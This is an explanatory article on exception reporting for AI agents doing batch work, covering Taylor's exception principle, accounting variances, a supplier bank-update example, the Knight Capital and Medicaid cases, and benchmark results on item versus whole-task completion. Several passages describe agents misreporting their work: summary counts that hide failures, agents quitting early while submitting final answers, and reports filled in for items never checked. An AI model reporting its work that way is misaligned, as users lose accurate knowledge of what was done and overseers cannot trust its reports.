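# Exception reporting for agents doing batch work, and the failures that totals hide

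## What is management by exception, and how does it apply to an agent's batch work?

Management by exception is a way of supervising work in which someone sets an expected result in advance, compares the actual results with it, and tells the person in charge only about the cases that differ. Its appeal is that the person in charge doesn't have to review the rest. Accountants review budgets this way, and project managers use it to decide when to raise a problem with their boards. People also do it when they give an AI agent a long repetitive job and read only a one-line summary afterward, though usually without having set an expected result or arranged for the comparison.

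The idea goes back at least to Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", who presented a long paper on running factories to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 1903. The book edition, *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911), names the idea the "exception principle" and covers it in a single dense paragraph.

### Taylor's exception principle

Taylor describes a manager swamped by letters and reports, who puts his initial or stamp on every one and thinks this keeps him in close touch with the business. Taylor wanted the manager to get only "condensed, summarized, and invariably comparative reports" covering every element of the management. An assistant first goes over these reports and points out the exceptions, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager can then see in a few minutes whether things are getting better or worse, and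 spend the rest of his day on policy and on judging the important men under him.

The word "comparative" matters because a figure for last week's output can be an exception only relative to a baseline. Taylor allowed two baselines, past averages and standards, and they can give different results. If a shop has always wasted a tenth of its steel, its waste will look normal compared with its past average but terrible compared with a standard based on what a decent shop wastes.

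Taylor's manager receives a summary of the whole business with the exceptions marked, so he can see if the foundry's figures are missing. If he received only the exceptions, he could not tell a foundry with no problems from one that had sent no figures.

The assistant does the marking, so a foreman whose figures look bad doesn't get to decide whether they are bad enough to mention. Taylor did let workers report on themselves. In the next paragraph he has workmen fill in their own time cards, because he thinks they do it better and more cheaply than a timekeeper walking round the shop. But each card then passes through a series of clerks on its way to the pay sheet, and a workman who has left something out gets the card back and no pay entry until he corrects it. So the worker supplies the record, other people check it, and someone else picks out what the manager should look at. Taylor also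 wanted inspectors at work before anybody pushed the men for more output, because otherwise quantity would probably go up while quality went down.

Later versions often keep the labour-saving part and drop the rest. In AccountingTools' *Management by exception definition*, managers hear about results only when they differ substantially from the budget. Under its sample rule, the company controller notifies them of expenses that exceed expectations by $10,000 or 20%, whichever is greater. Managers no longer get the full summary, and under that sample rule they don't hear about the good exceptions either. This matters because an expense that comes in far too low may be a bill that nobody has entered yet.

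In *The Forgotten Branch of Management by Exception* (2017), Kenkel, an agricultural economist at Oklahoma State University, complains that managers of farm cooperatives investigate only when too much feed goes missing from the warehouse. When unusually little goes missing, they congratulate the man who runs it and never find out what he did right. Kenkel was thinking of profit, but ignoring unusually good results is just as bad for catching mistakes. A batch that an agent finishes in a tenth of the usual time is also worth checking.

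Project management often has no separate marker. PRINCE2, a widely used method for running projects, sets tolerances for time, cost, quality, scope, risk and benefit. PRINCE2 wiki's *Manage by Exception* gives an example in which the tolerance on cost is 10% either way. If costs rise by 2%, the project manager deals with it and the project board doesn't need to know. If they rise by more than 10%, the project manager sends the board an exception report. The board still gets regular reports, but it relies on the project manager to report trouble in their own project. That can work well when a breach also shows up somewhere else, such as in invoices, but it works less well when the only evidence is the word of the person reporting it.

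### Standards and variances

Taylor's assistant needed something to compare the figures with, and standard costing, which spread through manufacturing in the 1920s, routinely provided it. The company calculates in advance what one unit of a product should cost in materials, labour and overheads, and accountants then compare each period's actual costs with those standards. The difference is called a variance, which is unrelated to variance in statistics. In Pearson's *Glossary of management accounting terms*, a variance is adverse when the actual cost exceeds the standard cost and favourable when it is less. Many accountants write "unfavourable" instead of "adverse".

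An exercise in Lumen Learning's *Chapter 8* (2015), part of a managerial accounting course, has figures small enough to follow. A cutting department makes 8,000 units in July. The standard allows 2 square feet of material per unit, so 16,000 square feet in all, at $2.40 a square foot. The company actually buys 16,400 square feet at $2.20, and the department uses 16,160 of them. The two variances come out as follows:

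- Price: the company saved $0.20 on each of 16,400 square feet, a favourable variance of $3,280.
- Usage: the department used 160 square feet more than the standard allowed, and at $2.40 each that is an unfavourable variance of $384.

Together, the two variances make July look like a success, $2,896 better than standard. A manager who saw only that net figure would not learn that the cutting room had used too much material. The two variances may be connected, since cheap material can be of poor quality and spoil on the cutter. The same problem set includes questions about when a company might see a large favourable price variance together with a large unfavourable usage variance, and whether favourable variances are always desirable.

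The net figure is a roll-up, a single number that summarises many. Accountants split it into price and usage because different people can act on each.

Managers choose how strict to make the standard, and that choice changes what shows up as an exception. Pearson's glossary distinguishes an ideal standard, which assumes the most efficient conditions possible, from a currently attainable one, which assumes normally efficient conditions. Against an ideal standard, nearly every month will look bad, and managers would probably stop reading the reports. Taylor's sample instruction card for a machinist included both sorts of figure. It gave 65 minutes as the proper time for a job and offered the bonus to a man who finished within 108 minutes the first time he did it. A man who took 90 minutes on his first attempt would exceed the proper time by 25 minutes but still earn the bonus.

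### The four parts of an exception system

Even outside factory accounting, management by exception needs a standard, a measurement of what happened, a threshold beyond which a gap gets reported, and a person who acts on the report. The glossary's entry for "feedback control" covers nearly all of this: compare the outputs achieved with the outputs desired, and take corrective action if necessary. The entry only implies the threshold, in the words "if necessary".

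For a long time, people were vague about what counts as an exception. Lewis (1976), in *Change Identification*, complained that very little in the literature explained this, even though nobody can manage by exceptions without knowing it. He defined an exception as "a significant change with an identifiable cause". The definition in the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants' dictionary entry, *gestion par exception*, also includes causes. Under that definition, management should hear about the gaps between results and forecasts and about what produced them.

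It is more practical to define an exception as anything a rule flags for attention, whether or not something is wrong with it. Known causes are worth reporting, but they are less useful in the definition because a cause usually becomes clear only after an investigation, and someone has to decide what to investigate before then. Choosing the rule is a separate problem that involves both statistics and economics.

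Report designers most easily take for granted the person who acts on an exception. In a Lumen Learning problem, the fictional Rebokk Company used $12,420 of material on work that should have needed only $9,000 worth. The report splits the excess into $2,070 for price and $1,350 for usage. But $270 of the price variance comes from paying 60 cents too much for each of 450 extra pounds. The purchasing officer says he would never have bought those pounds if production had not wasted material. The production manager says prices are not his department. The company has a standard, an accurate measurement and a flagged variance, but no one will take responsibility for the $270.

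### Two other meanings of the phrase

In programming, a program raises an exception when it hits a condition its normal path can't handle, such as a missing file or a server that doesn't respond. Either another piece of code then handles the exception or the program stops. These exceptions overlap only loosely with exceptions in the manager's sense, because a program can raise a dozen of them, retry each time and finish the job correctly, or raise none and still enter the wrong number in the right field.

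In human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, management by exception is a way of sharing control in which the computer chooses an action and carries it out unless a person vetoes it. The person's silence counts as permission for the action, and researchers have run experiments on how well people notice when they should object. In exception reporting, the work has usually already happened, and the absence of a report means that nothing crossed a threshold. A system can combine the two, but a person who receives exception reports doesn't necessarily have a veto.

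### Agents, items, batches and ledgers

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act, for example by reading files, operating other software and filling in forms. It uses the result of each step to choose the next, until it stops or something stops it. Much of the dull work that people would like to give to agents is the same small job repeated many times.

An item is one unit of that work, such as a record to update or a file to review. The batch is the full set of items that the user asked for. A run is one execution of the agent on a batch, from the instruction to the final report. The final report is the account that the agent gives its user at the end, and it may be one sentence long. A ledger is a table that records what happened to each item, with one row per item, keyed by an identifier such as a supplier number.

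*Subagents*, a documentation page for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes an experimental batch feature that already produces ledgers like this. The user supplies a spreadsheet with one row per item and can name the column that identifies each one. Codex starts a separate worker agent for every row, waits for the full batch to finish, and exports a new spreadsheet with the original data plus each item's identifier, status, last error and worker's result. Every worker must report exactly once, and if one quits without reporting, Codex marks an error in that row.

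This comes quite close to Taylor's summary that covers everything. Each item that went in comes out as a row, and if a worker returns nothing, the row shows an error. It helps less with his other requirement, because the result in each row is the worker's own report on its item. The user can require a fixed format for the result, but a worker could fill it in correctly for a file it never opened.

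### Fifty suppliers

Suppose a company has 50 suppliers that have changed banks, and each has sent in a form with its new account number. An accounts clerk gives an agent the forms and access to the payment system, and asks it to update the bank details of all 50. The agent's final report is "47 of 50 done".

The batch is the 50 suppliers, and each supplier's record is an item. The standard is that after the run, every record should hold the account number from that supplier's own form, and nothing else in the record should have changed. Measuring this properly would mean comparing each saved record with the form, not just counting how many times the agent pressed "save". The threshold for a single record is zero errors, because one wrong digit can send a payment to a stranger. The clerk is the person who acts, and has to do so before the company next pays its bills.

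In Taylor's shop, the workman filled in the card, clerks checked it, and an assistant marked the exceptions. In this case, the same agent changed the records, counted its own successes, and chose what to tell the clerk.

A failure is an item that the agent did not process correctly, whether or not anyone noticed. An exception is an item that a rule has flagged. Suppose the company's rule flags any record that the payment system rejects, and any new account in a different country from the supplier's address. One supplier leaves a digit off its form and the system rejects the number, so that record is both a failure and an exception. The rule also flags an Irish supplier's new account in Lithuania, although the agent copied the number correctly. The clerk rings the firm and finds everything in order, so this exception is a false alarm and not a failure.

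Two suppliers have nearly the same name, Harlow Paper and Harlow Print, and the agent has put Harlow Print's new account number into both records. The number is genuine and in the right country, so the system saves it and the rule flags nothing. The Harlow Paper record is a miss, meaning a failure without an exception, and the agent has counted it among the 47.

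## What does "47 of 50 done" leave out?

A clerk who reads "47 of 50 done" learns how many bank details the agent counts as updated and how many it doesn't. Suppose for now that the count is accurate, so exactly 47 records are correct and three are not. The clerk still lacks most of the information about those three that is needed to pay the right people.

### Which three failed

Three failures among 50 suppliers can fall in (50 × 49 × 48) / 6 = 19,600 different ways, and the count is equally consistent with all of them. One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely options, so identifying the right combination among 19,600 equally likely ones takes log₂ 19,600, or about 14.3 bits. With a suitable code, that would fit in two characters of plain text, which hold 16 bits. Listing the three suppliers by name would still take only one line.

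Finding the three failures afterward takes much more work than listing them in the report would have. If the clerk compares records with forms in random order, the third failure will turn up on average at about the 38th record (3 × 51 / 4 = 38.25). The clerk can stop there only by trusting that exactly three failed, and otherwise has to check all 50.

An agent that actually counted three failures must have had the names of the three failed items, but it left them out when it wrote the summary.

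### What the three are worth

Suppose the company owes its 50 suppliers $500,000 in total, and owes $406,000 of that to the three whose records failed. The run is 94% complete by count but 19% complete by value, because the 47 good records cover only $94,000. If the three failures had been small suppliers owed $200 each, the run would have been 99.9% complete by value, but the final report would have been the same.

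Large suppliers may be more likely to be among the failures, because a supplier with several subsidiaries, each with its own account, has a longer form and a record that is easier to get wrong. Failures can also be weighted by something other than money owed. The company may owe $300 to the only firm that makes a part it needs, and care more about that payment than about a $50,000 one. The user has to choose the weighting, since the agent can't determine it from the records.

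Value also affects anything that someone calculates from the completed items. Suppose the agent adds that the average balance among the suppliers it updated is $2,000. That is correct, since $94,000 / 47 = $2,000. But the average over all 50 suppliers is $10,000, so anyone who takes the 47 as typical will be wrong by a factor of five, despite having 94% of the data. The general rule is:

average of completed items − average of all items = failure rate × (average of completed items − average of failed items)

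In this example, the three failed suppliers have an average balance of $135,333, so the error is 0.06 × ($2,000 − $135,333), or −$8,000. Survey statisticians call this nonresponse bias, because the same problem arises when people don't answer a survey. The count gives the failure rate but not the gap between the two averages. That gap tends to be small if failures are random, which makes the 47 a decent sample, but it can be large if the agent tends to fail on the longest contracts or the messiest records. A bigger batch won't help, because 5,000 items with the same pattern of failure would have the same bias.

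### What the three have in common

Suppose the company has three suppliers in Portugal, and those are the three that failed. The success rate is 94% overall and zero in Portugal. If the three failures were random, the chance of their being exactly those suppliers would be 1 in 19,600.

The clerk shouldn't take that figure quite at face value, because three suppliers that shared a bank or a first letter would have looked just as striking, and with so many possible patterns, some coincidence is fairly likely. Still, the pattern is a good reason to look for a single cause. Portuguese account numbers in the international format have 25 characters, and the payment system's field may be too short for them. If so, lengthening the field would fix all three records and prevent the same failure next month. If the three were instead the last ones on the list, it's more likely that the agent stopped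 early, and lengthening the field wouldn't help.

### What state the failed records are in

A failed record may be untouched. It still holds the old account number, and the clerk can simply have the agent try again.

A record may also be half-written, with the new bank's name next to the old account number. Someone has to finish or reverse the change. A second run might not fix it, because the agent could see the new bank name and conclude that it had already updated the record.

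If the agent changed the record wrongly, the clerk may need the old number, which is no longer in the record, and may have to stop a payment already on its way. Running the same agent on the same form again could easily repeat the mistake.

The agent can also count a correct record as a failure if the system saves the change but its reply gets lost. If the agent then repeats a payment, it sends the money twice, though repeating a bank update does no harm.

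In 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, attempted a repair without knowing which part had failed, and it was costly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gives the details. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight ran a program on eight servers that broke customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. In late July 2012, a technician copied new code onto the servers in stages and missed one. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that signaled to this function when an order was filled, and hadn't retested the function. The new code reused the switch that had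 turned the old function on.

On the morning of 1 August, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth received 212 orders and sent out smaller ones without stopping, which led to more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The unwanted shares piled up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where they were coming from. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers still had the old function, and new orders now set it off there as well. Knight lost over $460 million.

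The update was seven-eighths complete by count. A list of the eight servers with the version of the code on each would have revealed the one that was missed, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the incident. That is easier to see afterward, and Knight had many other weaknesses. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't review them.

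Knight's loss also shows a limit of weighting by value. In the supplier example, each failed item is weighted by the money the company owes on it. But a failed item can cause far more damage than it was worth, and a percentage complete, weighted or not, can't reflect that.

### What "done" can mean

All of this assumes the count is accurate. A report of "50 of 50 done" would leave no doubt about which items failed, since it means none did, but the clerk would still have to trust that "done" and "50" are correct.

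"Done" has at least four meanings for a bank update, each stricter than the one before:

| Meaning of "done" | What has to be true | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | The agent tried to change the record | The system rejected the number because a digit was missing |
| Accepted | The system saved the record without an error | Two digits are the wrong way round, and the system checks only the length |
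| Valid in form | The number has the right length and its check digits agree | The number is genuine but belongs to another supplier |
| Correct | The saved number matches the supplier's own form, and nothing else has changed | The supplier wrote the wrong number on the form |

Harlow Paper's record, which holds Harlow Print's account number, passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. Agents will be most tempted to use the second test, because the system responds to a save without any extra work on their part.

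People also confuse these meanings without intending to deceive. A market rule required Knight's chief executive to certify every year that the firm's risk controls complied with it. The certificate he signed in March 2012 stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. According to the SEC, this was a drafting error that he didn't notice, and he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had already signed certificates with a similar error. Knight's staff also disagreed about whether some of their regular reviews required them to evaluate the controls or only confirm that they existed. Two people could have marked such a review as done and meant different things.

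A count of completed items also leaves out work that nobody wanted. One part of Knight's order system had correctly detected that the customers' orders were filled. "212 of 212 orders filled" would have been true while the router was still sending out huge numbers of extra orders. The SEC criticised Knight for lacking a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. In the supplier example, an agent would make the equivalent mistake if it updated all 50 records correctly and also overwrote a 51st.

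### What "50" counts

The clerk in the example handed over 50 forms, so the clerk knows how many there should be. Often, though, the agent has to find the items itself. Suppose the clerk asks it to update every supplier with a pending bank change, and the payment system has 137 of them. Many systems return long lists one page at a time. If a page holds 50 entries and the agent requests only the first page, it will update 50 suppliers and report "50 of 50 done", even though it has updated only 36% of the suppliers with pending changes.

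That report looks correct because both figures come from the same incomplete list. A round total like 50 or 100 weakly suggests that the agent stopped at the end of a page. Checking the total requires a count from another source, such as the number of forms in the clerk's inbox. The denominator can also be wrong in smaller ways. An agent that drops three files it couldn't open may report "47 of 47", and two forms from the same supplier may count as two items.

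The worst denominator errors come from choosing the wrong unit, so that the system processes something other than what the rules define as an item. Something like this happened across much of the United States in 2023, when states were renewing people's coverage under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. States run Medicaid under federal rules and normally check each year whether everyone enrolled still qualifies. During the pandemic, Congress offered states extra funding on the condition that they keep people enrolled. Enrolment had grown to about 86 million by April 2023, when states could start removing people again.

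A state has to begin each renewal with the data it already holds, such as wage records. If the data show that a person still qualifies, the state renews the coverage without asking for anything. Otherwise, it sends a form. On 30 August, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, wrote to the states because some of them were deciding renewals by household. CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023) explains that the rules require a decision for each individual. In the states that decided by household, if the data couldn't settle one parent's case, the state sent a form covering the whole family. If nobody returned it, everyone lost coverage, including children whom the state already had enough information to renew.

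The fault hit children hardest because their income limits are higher. In most states, the limit for adults in the main income-based group is at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children is 255%. In Wyoming, children qualify up to 200% of the poverty level and their parents only up to 48%, according to Axios' *Biden admin warns states about kids losing Medicaid coverage* (2023). In a Wyoming family with income at the poverty level, the children would qualify but their parents would not.

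In September 2023, CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023) announced that 30 states had reported the fault and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. GAO's *Medicaid* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, later put the count at about 420,000 people in 28 states, all of whom had their coverage back by January 2024. A 29th state fixed the fault before anyone lost coverage. The number of people affected varied widely by state, from fewer than 5,000 in each of 15 states to more than 50,000 in each of two others.

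All this time, states were sending CMS monthly figures, including how many renewals they had carried out and how many people they had removed. A child removed by mistake adds one to each of those figures, just like an adult who no longer qualifies. Some states didn't know they had a problem. Illinois officials told the GAO they hadn't understood the guidance to require a separate review for each person. The state had programmed its system to review households instead, so it could have reported in good faith that its reviews were done.

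A slightly more detailed total might have revealed the fault. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2023), a policy research centre, suggested comparing children's share of the people removed with their share of the people enrolled. Children are more likely than adults to still qualify, so their share of removals should be smaller. If the two shares are close, something may be wrong. An even spread was the suspicious result here, whereas in the Portuguese example it was a cluster of failures in one group. The comparison can't identify individual children who lost coverage, but it requires only a breakdown by age and someone who knows what to expect.

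States that lacked a list of the people affected faced the clerk's problem on a much larger scale when they had to repair the damage. CMS told states to reinstate everyone affected. A state that couldn't quickly work out which members of a household the fault had hit had to reinstate the whole household, even though some of those people might not qualify. If a state chose to pause renewals while it fixed its system, but couldn't accurately identify the people or households affected, it had to pause all of its Medicaid renewals.

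### How errors cancel out

When a roll-up adds amounts of money, errors in opposite directions can cancel, as the cutting department's two variances partly did. They can also cancel completely. Suppose a factory's standard for a month's output is 9,700 kilograms of material at $5.00, which comes to $48,500. The factory actually buys and uses 10,000 kilograms at $4.85, which also comes to $48,500. The two variances are:

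- Price: $0.15 saved on each of 10,000 kilograms, a favourable variance of $1,500.
- Usage: 300 kilograms too many at the standard price of $5.00, an unfavourable variance of $1,500.

The net variance is zero, although the factory used 3% more material than it should have. Similarly, if an agent entering invoices records $1,500 too much for one supplier and $1,500 too little for another, the batch total will still match to the cent. Even a count of changed records can match if the agent skips one supplier on the list and updates another that wasn't on it.

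In his doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Conventional and Statistical Methods of Accounting Variance Control*, Koehler (1967) criticised the accounting profession for relying on summary reports, which he said can hide problems in two ways. A significant variance in one operation can be "off-set" by ordinary variation in the department's other operations, and a bad spell within a single operation can be "averaged-out" by ordinary results at other times in the same period.

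Koehler illustrated the second version with an invented meat-packing plant where 50 cutters each butcher 20 cows. The standard time per cow is 245 minutes. In 600 of the 1,000 jobs, the time varies only by chance. The other 400 have a specific cause that someone could find, such as dull knives, illness or lack of training. The average over all 1,000 jobs is 251 minutes, about 2% above the standard. Accountants commonly ignored any variance under 10%, so nobody would have looked into those 400 jobs until the average reached about 270 minutes. Koehler's list of causes also included cutters who had become faster, so the average hid improvements as well as problems.

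Koehler made up the causes and the times, so his example shows only that this can happen. He conceded that the probability is difficult to evaluate. The average also contained a warning, which makes the example weaker evidence against averages. Averages over many jobs should vary much less than single jobs do. Koehler calculated that the average would nearly always fall between 244.4 and 245.6 minutes if only chance were involved. He seems to have based that range on 600 jobs, and it would be slightly narrower for 1,000, but 251 is far outside it either way. A better rule could therefore have caught the problem from the summary alone, but the foreman still wouldn't have known which cutters needed sharper knives.

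Errors in different places can also cancel out. The GAO reports that system errors in Texas wrongly removed about 100,000 people from Medicaid, while a defect in California wrongly kept about 175,000 enrolled. The California error did not help the people in Texas who lost coverage. But if both errors had been present on the same day, national enrolment would have been only about 75,000 too high, even though about 275,000 people would have had the wrong status.

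### When a bare total is enough

Sometimes a total is all anyone needs. Suppose an agent makes small preview images for 10,000 photographs on a website and reports "9,940 of 10,000 done". If a preview is missing, the site displays the full photograph, which loads a bit more slowly. A separate program retries any missing previews every night, so the site's owner doesn't need to do anything about the other 60.

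This works because the photographs are interchangeable, a failure does no real harm while it lasts, and the retries are automatic. It therefore makes no difference which photographs failed, and no person has to know where to look. The nightly program still identifies the 60 failures from the site itself, but the owner doesn't have to read which ones they were.

If any one of these conditions fails, the total is no longer enough. If ten of the photographs are on the front page, the owner will want to know whether those ten worked. If a failed attempt damages the original photograph, 60 failures are an emergency. If no nightly program retries the failures, someone needs a list of them. Retrying also won't fix a corrupt file, so if the total stays at 9,940 for a week, somebody should look at the remaining 60.

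The 50 suppliers meet none of the conditions. The company owes them very different amounts, a failure can misdirect a payment, and retrying can't supply a digit that a supplier left off its form.

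## How often do agents finish every item?

An agent can be reliable on single items and still make at least one mistake in most batches. Suppose it has to update 50 supplier records, with a 98% chance of getting each one right, and that mistakes are independent. On average, it gets 49 right, but the chance that it gets all 50 right is only 36% (0.98^50).

The 98% is item completion, the share of items the agent does correctly. The 36% is whole-task success, the share of runs in which it does everything required. The gap widens quickly as the batch grows. With 500 suppliers, the agent would still get 98% right on average, but only about one run in 24,000 would be perfect. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, the agent can make at most about one mistake per 1,000 records with 50 suppliers, and about one per 10,000 with 500.

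### Mistakes that come in groups

In practice, mistakes in the same batch often share a cause. Suppose ten of the 50 forms ask for the change to take effect next month. In one run out of ten, the agent misreads the instruction about dates and changes all ten accounts immediately. It never makes any other mistake. The agent still averages one failure per run, so item completion is still 98%, but it now gets all 50 right in 90% of runs.

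If every batch of 50 forms contains exactly one that the agent can't read, item completion is 98% and whole-task success is zero. If the agent instead fails on all 50 forms in 2% of runs and on none in the others, item completion is still 98%, but whole-task success is also 98%. An item completion of 98% is therefore compatible with any whole-task success from 0% to 98%, so both need to be measured.

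### One table, three scores

Wong, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured both for web research in *WideSearch*. Their benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems, has 200 questions that each require a table as the answer. For one question, the table must list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with the date, tour, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows.

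Each table is scored by cell, by row and as a whole. The cell and row scores use F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's entries that are right) with recall (the share of the correct entries that the agent supplied). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. The table as a whole succeeds only if nothing in it is missing, extra or wrong.

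The best agents at release scored 62.2 by cell and 38.5 by row, and got 5.1% of whole tables right. Recall was well below precision, so the agents' main problem was leaving things out. Ten people each did two tables alone, with any tools and unlimited time, and got four of the 20 right (20%).

Even the agents' 5% rate of perfect tables is far higher than it would be if errors were independent. With a 62% chance of getting each cell right, they would complete a table of just 100 cells perfectly less than once in a billion billion attempts. The agents must have done very well on some tables and badly on others.

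The whole-table score also depends heavily on the grader. Wong and colleagues found that their automatic grader agreed with human experts about 98% of the time. At that rate, it would disagree with them on about 20 cells in a 1,000-cell table. Marking a single correct cell wrong is enough to fail the whole table, so some of the failed tables may have been correct.

Scores have risen since. In *SearchOS-V1*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a team of search agents that share a map of the table. The map is stored outside the agents' conversations and lists each cell as missing, filled, uncertain or unreachable. On the original questions, the system scores nearly as well as a person working alone when graded by cell, but not when graded by row. The map covers only the rows that the agents have discovered, so a full map doesn't prove that the table is complete.

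*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) tested 20 agents on a Korean successor with 228 tables. The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 19.3% of the tables, the best whole-table result from 2026.

| Test and system | By cell | By row | Whole tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch, best agents in 2025 | 62.2 | 38.5 | 5.1% |
| WideSearch, people working alone | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20% |
| WideSearch, SearchOS in 2026 | 80.3 | 56.5 | – |
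| Ko-WideSearch, GPT-5.5 in 2026 | – | 53.7 | 19.3% |

The Korean tables have about 64 cells on average, against nearly 1,500 in the original, so the results don't show that agents became four times better at completing whole tables. Jeong also reports an "Item-F1" of 92.8, which measures only whether the agent found the right rows. The agents usually did, but then got something in those rows wrong. Cells with free-text answers failed most often, though a few of those answers may have been right in different words, since the scoring program compares text and not meaning.

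### When one item depends on another

The rows in a table of concerts are fairly separate, but in a lot of office work, one item feeds into the next. Liu, Su and colleagues tested this kind of work in *SkillHorizon* (October 2026), using seven simulated business environments: finance, field maintenance, social media campaigns, logistics, research, documentation and manufacturing. They generated 1,050 tasks and gave each one to five models, for 5,250 runs in all.

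They sorted the tasks into five sizes by how much text a simple rule-based program exchanged with its tools while completing each one. Completing the tasks also proved that they were possible. They measured the text in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The smallest tasks took up to about 64,000 tokens and the largest up to about a million. In finance, the smallest tasks contained 24 to 64 packages of work and the largest contained 480 to 1,152.

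A program then checked the final state of each environment. It counted the "local goals" the agent had met, which are roughly equivalent to items in this reference, and tested whether the agent had met every requirement of the task. The table gives both results as percentages.

| Model | Local goals, 64K | Local goals, 1M | Whole tasks, 64K | Whole tasks, 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 95.5 | 73.4 | 90.0 | 52.4 |
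| Qwen3.8-Flash | 94.3 | 48.9 | 82.9 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.9 | 56.1 | 74.8 | 26.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.3 | 21.3 | 78.6 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.9 | 34.1 | 51.4 | 1.9 |
| Mean | 90.4 | 46.8 | 75.5 | 22.3 |

Over all sizes and models, agents finished every item in 46% of runs. The whole-task success rate is almost the same, because only 11 runs met every local goal and still failed the task.

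The biggest gap between the two measures was in finance, where GPT-5.6 Sol met 85.8% of local goals at the largest size but completed none of the 30 tasks. Qwen and Grok each completed 20% of the same tasks, though they met fewer of the goals (74.5% and 55.8%). If each of the 480 items succeeded or failed independently, we would expect all the models to complete zero tasks, not just Sol. Grok must have completed six tasks and averaged about 45% of the goals on the other 24.

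Part of the reason is that the finance items depend on each other. The agent must close the accounts in up to 24 stages, and each closing needs the results from all of that stage's sources plus the previous closing. If the agent picks the wrong list of customer identities for one source, the error can carry into the totals and then into the final release. Corrections also arrive partway through and invalidate results that were right when the agent produced them. An agent can finish everything if it handles these links well, but if it handles them badly, it can complete most of the packages and still have nothing it can deliver.

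The social media tasks had a similar problem. Agents ran the supplied scripts without errors, but a later step sometimes rejected the output, for example because the audience figures were out of date. The rejection rate rose from 3.4% at the smallest size to 16.5% at the largest. An agent that counted each successful script as "done" would have included rejected work in its total.

Agents don't always fail on large tasks, though. Grok completed all 150 documentation tasks, including the largest, which had up to 105 pages. Liu and colleagues point out that the agent could repeat the same procedure on every page, even though the pages depended on each other. This repetition makes documentation the environment most like ordinary batch work, but the other models' results still varied widely. At the largest size, GPT-5.6 Sol finished 40.6% of the pages and none of the tasks.

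The software around the model also matters a lot. Liu and colleagues reran 50 of the finance tasks, ten of each size, with GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex. It completed 42, compared with nine of the same 50 in the main test. The rerun changed how the model called its tools, reached the provider and handled long conversations, so it's impossible to tell which change helped. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in the main test therefore apply only to that setup, and the model could score very differently in another product.

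### Stopping early

Agents rarely left work unfinished because they ran out of time or money. Each agent was allowed as many tool calls as the rule-based program had needed, plus a margin for mistakes. Only 6% of the failed runs used up this allowance, and in most of the others the agent ended the run by submitting a final answer.

Many of these answers came very early. Among failed final answers with measurements of both progress and tool use, Liu and colleagues counted those where the agent had met less than a quarter of the local goals and had more than half of its allowance left. The share was 2.4% at the smallest size and 54.0% at the largest. Such answers made up 36% of all runs at the largest size, including the successful ones. Moving the cut-off for unused allowance to 40% or 60% changes the 54.0% to 58.9% or 47.5%, so the result doesn't depend on the exact definition.

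In one documentation task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after finishing 11 of 81 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. The software asked if it was sure it wanted to end the entire task, and the model submitted again. The software hadn't yet replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, which can make an agent lose track in long runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped even sooner. When it submitted a failed final answer at the largest size, it had typically met about 1% of the goals and had 96% of its allowance left.

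Stopping early is an extreme case of mistakes that come in groups, because one decision leaves every remaining item undone. It is also one of the easier failures to fix if the user hears about it, since the agent can usually resume where it stopped. Agents were instructed to state accurately what remained unfinished, but they may not do so.

### Damage to work that was already right

An agent can also spoil content that it had no reason to change. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a test that measures this damage in 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. The test pairs every edit with one that reverses it. For example, the model splits a non-profit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger,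 so a program can score it without anyone writing out a correct answer.

After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, the documents from the three best models had lost 25% of their content on average. Those models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, which were at the frontier in April 2026. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. These percentages are drops in a similarity score that weights each field differently, not the share of words that were wrong. For example, changing 200 grams of butter to 800 in a recipe lowers the score a lot, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it at all.

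The damage was sparse but severe. About 80% of it came from round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least ten points, and many of the others were nearly perfect. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one of these large drops in 38% of its runs. A user who checked the first few edits and found them flawless could easily conclude that the rest didn't need checking.

When models damaged content, the weaker ones mostly deleted it, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Counting rows before and after an edit can reveal a deletion but not a wrong number in a remaining row. If that pattern holds, checks based on counts will become less useful as models improve.

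Scores were lower on longer documents. GPT 5.4's final score was 91.4 out of 100 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000. Edits that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local ones. Both results suggest that it is safer for an agent to change one record at a time than to rewrite a file that contains all of them.

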